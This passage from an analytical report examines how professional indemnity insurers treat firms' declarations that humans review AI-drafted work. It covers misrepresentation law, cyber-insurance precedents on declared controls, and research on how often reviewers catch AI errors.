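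Section 11 is little help to the firm with the unread memo itself. A proper review would have had some chance of catching the invented ruling, so skipping the review could have increased the risk, though the firm might argue that the reviewer would have missed the ruling anyway. How far section 11 applies to exclusions is less clear, because a firm does not "comply" with an exclusion the way it complies with a promise.

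Insurers of businesses can contract out of sections 10 and 11 if the harsher term is clear and they take sufficient steps to draw the firm's attention to it before the contract is made. A policy that met these conditions could suspend all cover after a single unreviewed document, even for unrelated claims.

### Rescission in the United States

American insurers usually respond to a false application by seeking rescission, which cancels the policy from the start. The insurer generally has to prove that the firm made a false statement and that it was material.

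State laws differ on what else the insurer must prove. In California, an unintentional misstatement can be enough if it is material. In New York, the insurer must show that it would have refused to make the contract if it had known the facts. Illinois allows rescission if the applicant intended to deceive, or if the misstatement materially affected the acceptance of the risk or the hazard assumed. Massachusetts requires either intent to deceive or an increased risk of loss. Texas courts have traditionally required proof of intent to deceive. A firm whose managing partner wrongly but sincerely declared that people review all AI output could therefore lose its policy in California but not in Texas.

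Rescission is generally all or nothing, so the insurer does not pay a share of the claim, such as 40%. But some professional liability policies protect partners who did not know that the application was false.

### Travelers v. International Control Services

The best-known recent dispute over a declared control concerned a cyber policy that the insurer Travelers issued to International Control Services (ICS), an Illinois electronics manufacturer with 150 employees. In December 2020, hackers used an administrator's username and password to break into ICS's systems and launch a ransomware attack. ICS disclosed the attack when it later applied for the policy and said it had improved its security, according to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022). The application asked specifically about multi-factor authentication, as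 Taft's *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims* describes. This control requires users to prove their identity in at least two ways, such as a password and a code sent to a phone.

ICS suffered another ransomware attack in May 2022 and reported it to Travelers. Travelers denied the claim and sued on July 6 to have the $1 million policy declared void (Reed Smith, 2022). Its complaint alleged that ICS "only used MFA to protect its firewall" and not its server or any other digital asset (Insurance Journal, 2022). It also alleged that the false statements had "materially affected the acceptance of the risk and/or the hazard assumed". Those words closely follow the Illinois statute, under which Travelers did not need to prove that ICS meant to deceive it.

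On August 26, about seven weeks after Travelers sued, the two companies asked the court to rescind the policy. They agreed that it was "null and void, from its inception" and that it would not cover any past, present or future claim, as Insurance Journal reported.

Because the companies settled, no judge decided whether ICS's answers were false or material. The case is therefore a weak precedent, but it shows how much a company can lose over a control it had only partly put in place. A law firm that checks AI-drafted court filings but not AI-drafted advice, and declares that it reviews all AI output, would be in a similar position. If the insurer rescinded its professional indemnity policy, the firm would have no cover for any client's claim, including claims over work done without AI.

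### Solicitors' minimum terms

Clients of solicitors in England and Wales have much more protection. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) requires law firms to buy cover on its minimum terms. Under the rules its board made in December 2024, an insurer cannot avoid the policy "on any grounds whatsoever", even if the firm obtained it by fraud. The insurer can reduce or refuse a claim only under an exclusion that the rules permit. They do not permit an exclusion for AI, or a sublimit on AI claims within the compulsory cover.

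Insurers accept these restrictions when they sign the SRA's *Participating Insurer's Agreement 2025* (2025). If a policy conflicts with the minimum terms, the insurer must follow the minimum terms, and the firm can enforce that duty itself. An AI exclusion in a solicitor's compulsory cover would therefore not protect the insurer, though the insurer could still put one in any cover above the minimum.

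The rules permit a cyber exclusion, but it must leave the firm's civil liability to clients covered. When the SRA proposed this exclusion in 2021, it explained that a firm's policy should cover losses from technology used to provide advice, including "auto-generated advice", and mentioned chatbots and AI. That explanation is evidence of the regulator's intent but is not a policy term.

After paying the client, the insurer may be able to recover some of the money. The SRA rules let a policy require reimbursement from anyone who knowingly or recklessly made or condoned a misstatement, to the extent that is "just and equitable" given the harm to the insurer. The insurer can recover from a company only if all its directors were involved. A partner who invented a review process might have to repay the insurer, but colleagues who believed the partner would not.

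If a solicitor lies to a client about the review and the lie causes the liability, the insurer can refuse to cover that solicitor, but it must still cover the innocent partners. A sole practitioner has no partners, so if he falsely assures a client that he has checked a memo, the client may have nobody insured to claim against.

### Surveyors and accountants

Surveyors also have a minimum policy wording, set by RICS, and *Professional indemnity insurance requirements UK* (RICS, 2024) told firms to buy that wording or something more comprehensive. The insurer Arch (2025) bases its policy on the 2025 version. Arch can avoid the policy only if the surveyor admits an intention to mislead or an arbitrator finally decides that there was one, so recklessness is not enough. Until then, Arch must keep paying claims. For a less serious misstatement, Arch can charge a "just and equitable additional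 premium" if it shows it would have refused the policy or offered different terms.

If Arch had charged a premium of £10,000 instead of £25,000, it might collect the £15,000 difference but would still have to pay the claim in full. It gives up any right to recover the claim payment from the surveyor unless someone's dishonest, fraudulent, criminal or malicious act contributed to the liability.

The RICS policy wording for UK firms in 2024–25 contained no AI exclusion, and the 2025 wording for Ireland lists none (RICS, 2025). The 2025 UK wording added a broad exclusion for cyber and data losses, according to the broker Howden. An insurer might try to apply it to AI errors, but it may not cover an error such as an invented comparable sale, because the tool may be running normally when it makes one.

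Both the 2024 UK wording and the 2025 Irish one also exclude valuations for secured lending, such as mortgages, unless a qualified or experienced person carried out the work or supervised whoever did. The insurer can agree to other arrangements in advance. RICS wrote the term with junior staff in mind, but an insurer could argue that it excludes a valuation that AI produced and nobody read. A surveyor who signed the valuation without reading it would reply that they had carried out the work themselves. Neither wording defines how close the supervision must be.

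Surveyors also have less room to treat review of AI outputs as optional. CMS's *RICS introduces mandatory AI standard for surveyors* (2026) reports that RICS members have had to meet a standard for their use of AI since March 9, 2026. An underwriter can now ask whether a firm meets that standard instead of inventing a test.

Chartered accountants in public practice must also have insurance. According to Lexis+, the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales sets the minimum wording that their insurers must use, under regulations in force since September 2024. That wording may be less generous than the solicitors' terms, so an accountant needs to check it for AI exclusions, remedies for misstatement and rights of recovery. A tax adviser whose professional body sets no minimum terms may have only the protection of the *Insurance Act*.

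The table applies the different terms to a £400,000 claim with a £25,000 excess, where the insurer charged a £10,000 premium but would have charged £25,000 had the firm described its review accurately. An "honest misstatement" is one that was neither deliberate nor reckless.

| Terms | Honest misstatement | Deliberate misstatement |
|---|---|---|
| *Insurance Act* alone | Insurer pays £150,000 | Insurer pays nothing and keeps the premium |
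| Solicitors' minimum terms | Insurer pays £375,000 and cannot recover it | Insurer pays £375,000 and may recover a fair amount from those responsible |
| Arch's surveyors' policy | Insurer pays £375,000 and might charge another £15,000 | Insurer pays nothing once the surveyor admits the deception or an arbitrator finally confirms it |

### Choosing and pricing firms instead

A solicitors' insurer that discovers a false statement about AI review after a claim can do little except pay and try to recover the money. It has far more control before the policy starts, when it can refuse to cover the firm or charge it more. The SRA lets insurers base the premium on a firm's claims history, its type of work and any other risk factors they choose, which could include how the firm reviews AI output.

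The insurer can also set a larger excess, but this is less effective than it looks because the excess does not apply to defence costs. Also, if the firm fails to pay its share within 30 days, the client can require the insurer to pay it instead. The insurer then has to try to recover that share from a firm that may have no money.

A discount based only on the firm's word is especially risky under these terms. An ordinary UK insurer that gave one to a careless firm could recover part of the lost premium by paying less on claims, but a solicitors' insurer would have to pay claims in full. The solicitors' insurer therefore has good reason to check the review before giving a discount, or to give none.

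Refusing to renew can also be expensive for the insurer. If the firm closes without finding another insurer, its existing one must generally cover claims made over the next six years. In 2020, the International Underwriting Association, whose members then insured most law firms, failed to persuade the regulator to let insurers cancel policies for unpaid premiums. Legal Futures' *PII underwriters warn solicitors after failing to change terms* reported that the association then warned firms to expect less choice and higher costs, particularly small firms doing property work. The dispute was not about AI, but it shows that insurers may become more selective and charge more when they cannot change the terms.

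Solicitors' insurers therefore have an unusually strong reason to investigate AI review before offering cover, even if competition leads them to accept short declarations.

### One missed review among 20,000

How much a firm risks by making a precise declaration depends on where the words appear. Compare these two:

The statement "AI output is subject to appropriate human oversight" is vague. A precise version would be "A qualified adviser reads every AI-drafted document and looks up every authority it cites before release."

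Suppose a UK firm without regulated minimum terms produces 20,000 AI-drafted documents a year and follows the precise procedure for all but one.

If the declaration is only on the proposal form, the firm should be safe with either version. One lapse before the firm made the statement makes the precise version false, but section 7 of the Act treats a statement as substantially correct if a prudent insurer would not consider the difference material. In the earlier model, one unread document adds less than £2 to the correct premium. If the lapse happened after the policy began, the statement was true when the firm made it.

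The result changes if the insurer makes the same words a condition of cover.

| Where the words appear and what happened | Vague declaration | Precise declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal form, one document unread | No remedy | No remedy, because the statement was substantially correct |
| Proposal form, most documents unread | Insurer may struggle to prove the statement false | Insurer has a remedy if it would have refused the firm or changed the terms or price |
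| Policy condition, one document unread | Firm probably met the condition | Insurer can refuse a claim over that document |

Precise wording on the form is little burden to an honest firm and gives the insurer a much stronger case against a firm that routinely approves documents unread. If the same wording is a policy condition, a firm that did carry out a real review can also be in breach. The colleague who reviewed the missed-error memo looked up most of its authorities but not the invented ruling, so the firm would have broken the condition and could lose its cover for the claim. A firm offered such a condition could ask the insurer to require "reasonable steps to ensure" that a qualified adviser checks every document. It would then have a good case for keeping its cover after an isolated lapse, but the partner who approves everything unread on Fridays would still break the condition.

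## How insurers check a declared control, before and after a claim

An insurer can act against the partner who approves memos unread on Fridays only if it finds out about him. Cyber and crime insurers have dealt with a similar problem for longer. They ask companies to declare their security controls, and some refuse claims when a declared control turns out to be missing. Their experience with login security and phone calls to confirm payments shows how far an insurer could check a declaration about human review.

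### Before the policy starts

Insurers mostly rely on what applicants tell them. Panda, Woods and colleagues (2019), in *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts*, interviewed nine cyber underwriters in the UK. Eight used forms that applicants fill in themselves, and seven also telephoned applicants. Three used external audits, and only one used on-site audits. The sample is small, but the reliance on forms is striking because declaring security controls could reduce the premium by as much as 25%.

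Early cyber insurers were much more demanding. According to *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance*, an applicant had to submit its security policy, the results of attempts to break into its systems, and the CVs of senior staff. The insurer then carried out its own physical and technical inspection. These requirements helped insurers tell high-risk applicants from low-risk ones and gave safer companies a way to prove they were safer. A comparable inspection of a tax firm would involve watching its reviewers work on real AI drafts.

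Inspections like that are expensive, and even asking too many questions hurts sales, according to *Effectiveness of Security Controls* (Seymour and Woods, 2024), a Coalition presentation to American insurance regulators. Seymour and Woods also observed that self-reported answers are unreliable. Solicitors' insurers face the same commercial pressure.

Even with a good form, insurers would still need to use judgement. In *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance* (2020), people who work in cyber underwriting and claims said that assessing a company's security is always partly subjective. One suggested that insurers should learn how effective a company's controls are, not just which ones it has. For human review, that would mean learning the share of AI errors that reviewers catch.

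### While the policy is running

Coalition monitors its customers' systems throughout the policy and alerts them to problems. It can do this because much of a company's network is visible from the internet. A professional indemnity insurer can't see from outside whether a colleague read a memo, so it would need the firm's permission to look at its records, or a policy term giving it the right to audit them. It could also send somebody on a risk visit to discuss the firm's procedures. The visitor would learn more by asking a reviewer to go through last week's drafts than by asking to see the AI policy.

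It is unclear whether any professional indemnity insurer, including the mutuals that lawyers own, has audited a firm's review of AI output. Brokers such as Lockton and Howden describe questions, summaries and declarations, but not audits. Insurers have little reason to publicise audits, so some may audit firms privately. A lawyers' mutual would be a natural candidate to do so because it insures a single profession and its members ultimately pay for each other's mistakes.

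MinterEllisonRuddWatts, a law firm, chose what to tell insurers in the London meetings it described. It thinks insurers most want to see rules or processes that require a human check. But an auditor might find little to inspect. The firm cites a 2024 survey by the technology company Datacom in which only 13% of businesses using AI had set up audit and governance frameworks for it.

### Multi-factor authentication

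The dispute between Travelers and International Control Services concerned multi-factor authentication, which is a setting in a computer system. Once an administrator switches it on for an account, nobody can sign in to that account without a second proof of identity. The system's settings record which accounts have it, and its logs record how people signed in.

Insurers began by asking whether companies had multi-factor authentication (MFA). Between 90% and 100% of applicants now say yes in the self-assessment that Marsh uses for insurance applications, according to Hinton (2026) in *Insurers Made MFA Standard. Now They Need To Ask Which Kind*. Marsh has concluded that having MFA no longer does much to distinguish one applicant from another.

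A firm can also truthfully answer yes when its control has a serious weakness. Hinton describes a manufacturer that required multi-factor authentication on every account but accepted codes sent by text message. An attacker intercepted the chief financial officer's login and used the account to make fraudulent transfers, which cost the company £150,000. A paper published in October 2026 by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law therefore recommends asking which accounts the control covers and which methods the company allows. Yubico, which worked on the paper, sells security keys and would benefit from stricter questions.

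Partial coverage causes a similar problem in AI review. Suppose the firm in the earlier model, with 400 faulty drafts a year, properly reviews 60% of its documents and approves the rest almost unread. Its reviewers catch 80% of the errors in the first group and 10% in the second, or 52% overall. Clients then receive 192 faulty documents a year, compared with 80 if the firm reviewed everything properly. The firm could honestly describe its review as thorough if it was thinking of the larger group.

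Cyber insurers can now check some answers by scanning a company's internet-facing systems for outdated programs or exposed remote access. They may also ask for internal evidence. Herzenstein (2026) says in *No MFA, No Policy* that insurers increasingly want exported access settings and sign-in logs as well as a written statement. His employer sells authentication software, so he has an interest in presenting insurers as strict. Insurers still miss some problems before a claim. Forrester, a research company, notes that the disputed answer from International Control Services came to light in a claims investigation.

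### Whether the answers predict claims

If answers to yes-or-no questions predicted losses well, insurers would have less need to verify them. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, published in 2023, compared companies' answers in the Marsh self-assessment with American claims from November 2020 to November 2021. The claims data included warnings to insurers about incidents that did not lead to a payment. For each question, the analysts calculated a "signal strength":

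> Signal strength = chance of a claim after answering no ÷ chance of a claim after answering yes

If 4% of the companies that answered no had a claim, compared with 2% of those that answered yes, the signal strength would be 2. A signal strength below 1 means that companies answering yes were more likely to have had a claim.

| What the company said it did | Signal strength |
|---|---|
| Uses tools that enforce secure settings across its systems | 5.58 |
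| Aims to fix high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 |
| Sends its staff test phishing emails at least once a year | 1.76 |
| Requires multi-factor authentication for all remote logins | 1.25 |
| Requires it for all administrator accounts | 0.85 |
| Requires it for the most sensitive data or systems | 0.84 |
| All three multi-factor answers together | 1.44 |

No single answer about multi-factor authentication did much to predict claims. Companies that answered yes to all three questions were about 31% less likely to have a claim than those without the controls. That difference is useful but small compared with the effect on individual accounts. Seymour and Woods cite research in which multi-factor authentication was associated with 98.56% fewer compromises of accounts whose passwords had leaked. They suggest that it becomes less effective when a company rolls it out to the whole organisation.

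The study looked at each question without adjusting for a company's other controls, so a high figure may only reflect that companies with that control are careful in general. The highest figure also depends on very few companies, because 96% said they had that control. The question about test emails is the closest to AI review, since those emails test whether people notice something wrong. But it asks only whether the company runs the tests, not how many employees fall for them.

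More recent results suggest that the quality of a control matters more than its presence. Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reported that a breach was 9% less likely with phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication than with other types. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025), which summarises the same research, links good outcomes more strongly to up-to-date training content and realistic tests than to the number of training sessions. The number of approvals a professional firm records may be a similarly poor measure of how well it reviews AI output.

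Answers can also change once companies know which ones insurers prefer. In the 2023 study, only 24% of companies aimed to fix high-severity flaws within seven days. Herzenstein reports that the share had reached 89% by 2025. Many may have improved, but some may only have adopted a more ambitious target. A professional firm can even more easily declare that people review all its AI output, because it doesn't have to buy or install anything to do so.

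External scans avoid this problem because a company can't improve its results just by giving a better answer. Seymour and Woods report that Coalition's customers were 2.5 times as likely to claim if they had exposed a common remote access service to the internet, and 33% more likely if they had an unresolved critical vulnerability. These are also correlations, and Coalition sells insurance that relies on scanning.

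Some evidence also suggests that checking helps insurers overall. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) found that the best-performing quarter of cyber insurers had loss ratios averaging 29% below the market's over eight years, and credited this partly to the controls they required and the advice they gave. The best quarter will always do better than average, so this is much stronger evidence if the same insurers stayed in the top group throughout. The paper acknowledges that scholars are generally sceptical that cyber insurers improve security.

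### The refused claim in Hamilton, Ontario

On February 25, 2024, attackers disabled about 80% of the city of Hamilton's network and demanded a ransom of about C$18.5 million. The city did not pay. By July 2025 it had spent C$18.3 million on response and recovery (Global News, *Ontario city facing full $18.3M cyberattack bill after insurer denies claim*, 2025). It claimed about C$5 million from its insurer, which paid none of it (CBC, *Insurance won't cover $5M in City of Hamilton claims for cyberattack*).

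The policy excluded losses from any breach whose root cause was the absence of multi-factor authentication. City staff had known about the requirement since autumn 2022. They began a pilot in a few departments in 2023 and were preparing to extend it to the rest when the attack happened. The city had an outside party review the insurer's refusal and then took no further legal action.

An insurer could have discovered this gap before the attack by asking for a list of the departments that used the control. Hamilton Independent reported that the city's auditor had also described weaknesses in its cybersecurity in 2021, and that most of the recommendations were still outstanding at the time of the attack. But the insurer did not need to check in advance, because the policy required the control and the city would bear the loss if it was slow to comply.

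The cause of the breach was harder to establish than the missing control. The city's acting chief information officer said the attackers would have got in even with multi-factor authentication, but the insurer concluded otherwise. A professional indemnity policy that excluded losses whose "root cause" was a lack of human review would lead to similar arguments. For the unread memo, the insurer could argue that anyone who looked up the invented ruling would have found it didn't exist. But if the memo had misjudged how a real ruling applied, the adviser could reply that a careful colleague might well have agreed with it.

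### Call-backs before a payment

Some crime and cyber policies make cover depend on whether a person takes a particular action. In a common fraud, a criminal poses as a supplier and emails a company new bank details. Brown & Brown's *The Ins and Outs of Social Engineering Coverage* explains that many standard crime policies require an employee who receives a request to transfer funds to call a phone number the company has already validated. Calling a number given in the email would not verify the request, because the criminal may answer.

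Ward and Smith's *Social Engineering Fraud and Your Crime Policy* says that some policies also require two people to authorise transfers above a set amount, and that cover for social engineering fraud often has a sublimit of $25,000 to $250,000. Professional firms buy this cover too. Snape's *AI sharpens attacks on law firms* (2026) reported that underwriting specialists had identified verification requirements as a key issue in law firms' cyber cover.

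Lowenstein Sandler (2023), which represents policyholders, complained that insurers still charge for this cover while making it much harder to use. If the employee makes the call, the real supplier will usually expose the fraud, leaving no loss to insure. The complaint would apply less strongly to a policy that required human review of AI output. Review is less reliable than a phone call at catching the problem, so even a careful firm would have some claims for the policy to cover.

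Carlton Fields describes a Minnesota case in which a criminal broke into the email account of a purchasing manager at SJ Computers and sent the chief executive invoices with new bank details. The chief executive called the supplier to confirm the change and left a voicemail. The payment deadline arrived before the supplier called back, so he paid without completing the check.

SJ Computers had $100,000 of cover for social engineering fraud and $1 million for computer fraud. It claimed first under the smaller cover and then under the larger one, as *Court Holds Social Engineering Fraud Does Not Trigger Computer Fraud Coverage* describes. In August 2022 a federal court rejected the computer fraud claim. The dispute was about which cover applied, so the decision does not settle whether a voicemail would satisfy a call-back clause. A voicemail would probably satisfy a clause that required the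 company to "attempt" verification, but it would not satisfy one that required the supplier to confirm the change.

The chief executive's actions were fairly easy to establish, because a call normally leaves a phone record and the supplier can say whether it received a message. Whether an adviser has read a memo is harder to establish, because reading involves no other party who could confirm it.

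### When it pays to investigate a claim

After a claim, an insurer has to decide whether to spend money checking whether the firm's declaration was true. Panda and colleagues modelled this decision as a game in which a company can get a discount by declaring security it does not have. If the company later suffers a loss, the insurer can pay at once or investigate first, and it refuses the claim if it finds the declaration was false.

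The insurer gains from investigating, on average, if:

> Chance that the declaration was false × size of the claim > cost of the investigation

If an investigation costs £15,000 and the claim is for £150,000, the insurer should investigate when it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the declaration was false. For a company that cares only about its average costs, lying does not pay if:

> Share of claims investigated × chance of a claim × size of the claim > discount

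The careless firm in the earlier model expects claims of £27,000 a year, and declaring careful review would save it £32,300 in premium. Even if the insurer investigated and refused every AI claim, the firm would still gain an average of £5,300 a year by lying. The discount is larger than the expected claims because the premium also covers the insurer's expenses and profit.

The real incentive to lie is weaker than that. Firms buy insurance because they don't want to risk a large loss, and Panda and colleagues assume the same about the companies in their model. A firm that lies may also lose its whole policy, and its professionals may face discipline. Even so, an insurer that relies on investigations should keep its discount small. With a £10,000 discount, it would need to investigate only 37% of claims.

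This calculation also assumes that investigators always recognise rubber-stamping. If they recognise it only half the time, the insurer has to investigate 74% of claims. If they recognise it a third of the time, even investigating every claim would not be enough. For solicitors' compulsory cover, the insurer has less reason to investigate, because it must pay the client whatever it finds.

### Why review is harder to verify

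The three controls leave different kinds of evidence.

| | Multi-factor authentication | Call-back | Review of an AI-drafted memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the firm declares | A system setting | A phone call | That someone examined the memo closely enough |
| Evidence it normally leaves | Settings and sign-in logs | Phone record | Approval, and perhaps notes or corrections |
| Who else could confirm it | A forensic investigator | The supplier | Usually nobody |
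| How the evidence can mislead | The setting covers only some accounts | The employee called the wrong number | The reviewer approved the memo without examining it |

An employee who calls to verify bank details learns whether they are genuine even if he is bored. Review, however, depends on the reviewer's attention. A bored reviewer can scroll to the end of a memo without noticing anything and approve it with the same click he would use after reading it carefully.

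Corrections are better evidence of review because a reviewer has to notice something to make one. But a good draft may not need any, and a reviewer may correct only the punctuation without checking the substance.

### Four failures and what insurers could have known

Courts and newspapers have described several cases in which professionals relied on invented material. These cases show what an insurer might have known about the professionals' checking before the failure became public.

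In *Ayinde v Haringey*, an English barrister cited five invented cases, although her duty not to mislead the court required her to make sure that her authorities were real. The opposing lawyers discovered the problem when they could not find the cases. According to MinterEllisonRuddWatts, she denied using AI, made further misleading statements and narrowly avoided contempt proceedings. An insurer that had asked her beforehand whether she used AI might have received the same denial.

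The High Court considered *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank* in the same judgment in 2025. In that case the invented cases came from the client, and his lawyers admitted that they had used his material without checking it. The judge in the original case found the false citations. The lawyers could truthfully have told an insurer that they did not use AI for research. Even an excellent policy on reviewing their own AI output might not have covered documents from a client. An insurer would have had to ask whether they checked every authority, wherever it came from.

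Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of the A$440,000 that a government department had paid for a report containing a made-up quotation from a court judgment and references to academic papers that did not exist. The department published the report in July 2025, and a Sydney University researcher then alerted the media. Deloitte said it had disclosed its use of AI and that correcting the errors did not change its conclusions. But a firm can tell a client it used AI without claiming that anyone checked the references. An insurer would probably have seen sound written quality-control procedures, since large consulting firms normally have them.

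Insurance Insider US reported that the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell came under scrutiny in April 2026 over a court filing with more than 40 AI errors and false citations. The article does not explain who found the errors or what review the firm required. The firm's size and reputation would reassure most underwriters, but they did not prevent the errors.

Someone outside the firm or chambers found the mistakes by looking up a source or recognising that it was false, except in the Sullivan & Cromwell filing, where the discoverer is not named. An insurer could do the same before offering cover, at least for public work. It could look up the references in a sample of a law firm's court filings or a consultancy's published reports, much as a cyber insurer scans a company's systems from outside.

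The earlier model shows roughly how much this would reveal. Suppose all the material errors are invented references. Then 0.4% of the documents that leave the careful firm contain one, compared with 1.8% at the careless firm. If the insurer checks 100 documents from each, it has a 67% chance of finding no errors at the careful firm and a 16% chance at the careless one. A clean sample is therefore about four times as likely under real review as under rubber-stamping, whereas five years without a claim was only twice as likely. The insurer couldn't check private tax memos this way, and a firm may take more care over work that outsiders will read.

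### What a missed error proves

After a claim, an investigator already knows which ruling was invented. They look it up, find nothing, and may wonder how any reviewer could have missed it. The colleague who read the memo and missed the error did not know which ruling to check.

An error that reached a client is 4.5 times as likely to come from the careless firm in the model as from the careful one. That is fairly strong evidence of carelessness, but the share of firms that are careless also matters. If one firm in ten is careless, two-thirds of the errors that reach clients come from careful firms, so an insurer that treated every missed error as proof of rubber-stamping would be wrong most of the time.

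Many errors in one document are stronger evidence that the check was missing or ineffective. If a reviewer catches 80% of false citations, a filing that still contains 40 would have started with about 200, which is implausible for most filings. A filing like Sullivan & Cromwell's therefore suggests that nobody effectively checked the citations, though someone may have read the legal argument carefully. It is much weaker evidence of how the firm reviews its other work.

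An insurer could reduce the effect of hindsight by giving the memo to several competent advisers without telling them that it contains an error. If most of them also missed the invented ruling, the original reviewer's failure to catch it would be weak evidence that he had not reviewed the memo.

### Privilege and confidentiality

Privilege and confidentiality also limit which files insurers can see. Legal privilege protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients about legal advice, and it belongs to the client. A law firm that let an insurer browse its advice files could breach its duty of confidentiality and put the client's privilege at risk. In England, this privilege does not generally cover accountants' tax advice, but accountants still owe their clients confidentiality.

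A client who sues the firm normally can't stop it from using the relevant file to defend itself, so the insurer gets to see that file. Other clients' files remain confidential, which is a serious obstacle when the insurer suspects that a reviewer habitually approves work without reading it. For example, the insurer needs information about 29 other memos to discover that the colleague who approved the unread one approved all 30 within a few minutes.

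An insurer may not need to read a firm's advice to clients to check how the firm reviews AI outputs. A list of approval times with the clients' names removed would show the pattern of approvals without disclosing any advice. For evidence about the quality of review, the firm could hire an independent auditor who is bound by confidentiality and reports only totals to the insurer. The firm could also ask clients to agree to such audits in its terms of engagement, though some would refuse.

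Privilege can also protect the firm's own investigation. After a cyberattack, a company's lawyers often oversee the inquiry so that opponents in a later lawsuit cannot obtain the findings. Seymour and Woods quote research by Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods in which an underwriter said that these lawyers shared very little information about investigations. Insurers therefore often had to underwrite on instinct. A professional firm that asks its lawyers to find out why nobody caught an invented ruling could leave its insurer in the same position.

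The insurer could require in the policy that the firm share the facts of any such investigation, including who approved the memo and when. The firm's lawyers might resist, because a written account showing that a reviewer never opened the memo would also help the client who is suing.

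## How well people catch errors in AI output

Even if an insurer could prove that a qualified colleague had read every AI-drafted memo, it would still need to know what share of the errors that colleague catches. The premium model used an assumed catch rate of 80% for a careful firm. In two recent experiments with planted errors, experts caught only 33% in one and 44% in the other.

If careful reviewers catch 40% of AI errors, an insurer that relied on the 80% figure would charge only a third of what it needed to cover the rest. It would have priced for reviewers missing 20% of errors when they actually miss 60%.

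### Experiments with known errors

The lower of the two figures comes from an experiment that Biro and colleagues published in 2025, which PcMED Project summarises in *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Twenty primary care physicians edited AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, and four of the 18 drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. On average the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Only one doctor fixed all four, yet 90% of the group called the drafts trustworthy.

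Twenty doctors each reviewed the same four faulty drafts, and they caught the error in about 27 of the 80 reviews, or 34%. The margin of error on that rate runs from roughly 24% to 45%, and the true uncertainty is larger because the study used only four faulty drafts. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether the doctors would have checked a human colleague's draft any better.

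In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had altered some of the ratings. The experts disagreed with 44% of the altered ratings and 10% of the correct ones. They caught 55% of four-point errors but only 29% of two-point errors, and they rarely changed their own ratings after noticing a problem. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. A reviewer's doubt about a ruling doesn't help the client or the insurer if the ruling stays in the memo.

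*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that measured how much bad AI advice harms doctors' diagnostic reasoning. The 44 doctors, who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the three altered cases account for the whole difference, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. The trial did not include a group without AI.

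The experiment closest to legal practice had a better result. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) asked 66 law students to check debt collection files against legal requirements, such as whether the creditor had sued in time. Students with an AI assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement than students without one, and both differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The assistant linked each recommendation to the relevant passage in the file. The researchers planted no errors among the assistant's own mistakes, so the study is better evidence about ordinary use than about how many errors a reviewer would catch.

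Review can also do much better than 44%. *For the record*, a literature review on automated clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Such errors are common and often look wrong, whereas an invented tribunal ruling looks like a real one.

### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer and overlook evidence against it. Researchers first studied it in aviation. *Black Box Warning* quotes Skitka and colleagues, who argued that automated cues make people less likely to put effort into finding other information.

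*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

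The experienced readers were more than twice as likely to resist a wrong suggestion, so Hopkins's proposed question about reviewers' qualifications has some value. But they still followed the wrong suggestion, or made some other mistake, more than half the time.

Some professionals instead trust AI too little. Gies Business (2026) describes experiments in which auditors who felt their AI skills were inadequate defensively discounted good AI-based advice. Such an auditor wastes the firm's time, but probably causes fewer claims than one who accepts all AI advice.

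### Rare errors

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with people searching images for target objects. The searchers missed a much larger share of the targets when targets seldom appeared.

A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each document encounters a material error about once a working day at the premium model's 2% error rate, and about once a week at 0.5%. Actual error rates can be similar. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research in which AI-generated clinical summaries contained hallucinations in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%, and comments that errors this rare can go unnoticed in each document but still add up.

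Reading a memo is different from searching an image, and the evidence from law is limited. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) found in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* that law students who had encountered several fabricated citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for students who had encountered none. Finding errors may have led students to check more, or students who already checked more may have found more fabrications.

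### Too little time

Worledge and colleagues also looked at how the Superior Court of Los Angeles checks debt cases without AI. Lawyers there spend an average of four minutes on each case, verifying more than a dozen requirements in files that average about 55 pages. Trained research assistants took 14.1 minutes to apply the researchers' guidelines to one file.

The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had ruled for the creditor. In 4% the court should have refused judgment, in 10% it should have awarded less, and in 32% the creditor should have corrected errors before the court ruled. The audit is not proof that lack of time caused these mistakes, but the court's reviewers were qualified, knew the rules and had the documents.

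Professional firms are similarly tempted to hurry, since careful checking can use up the time AI saves. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) makes this point about drafts like those the 20 physicians edited.

### Fluent text and nothing to check it against

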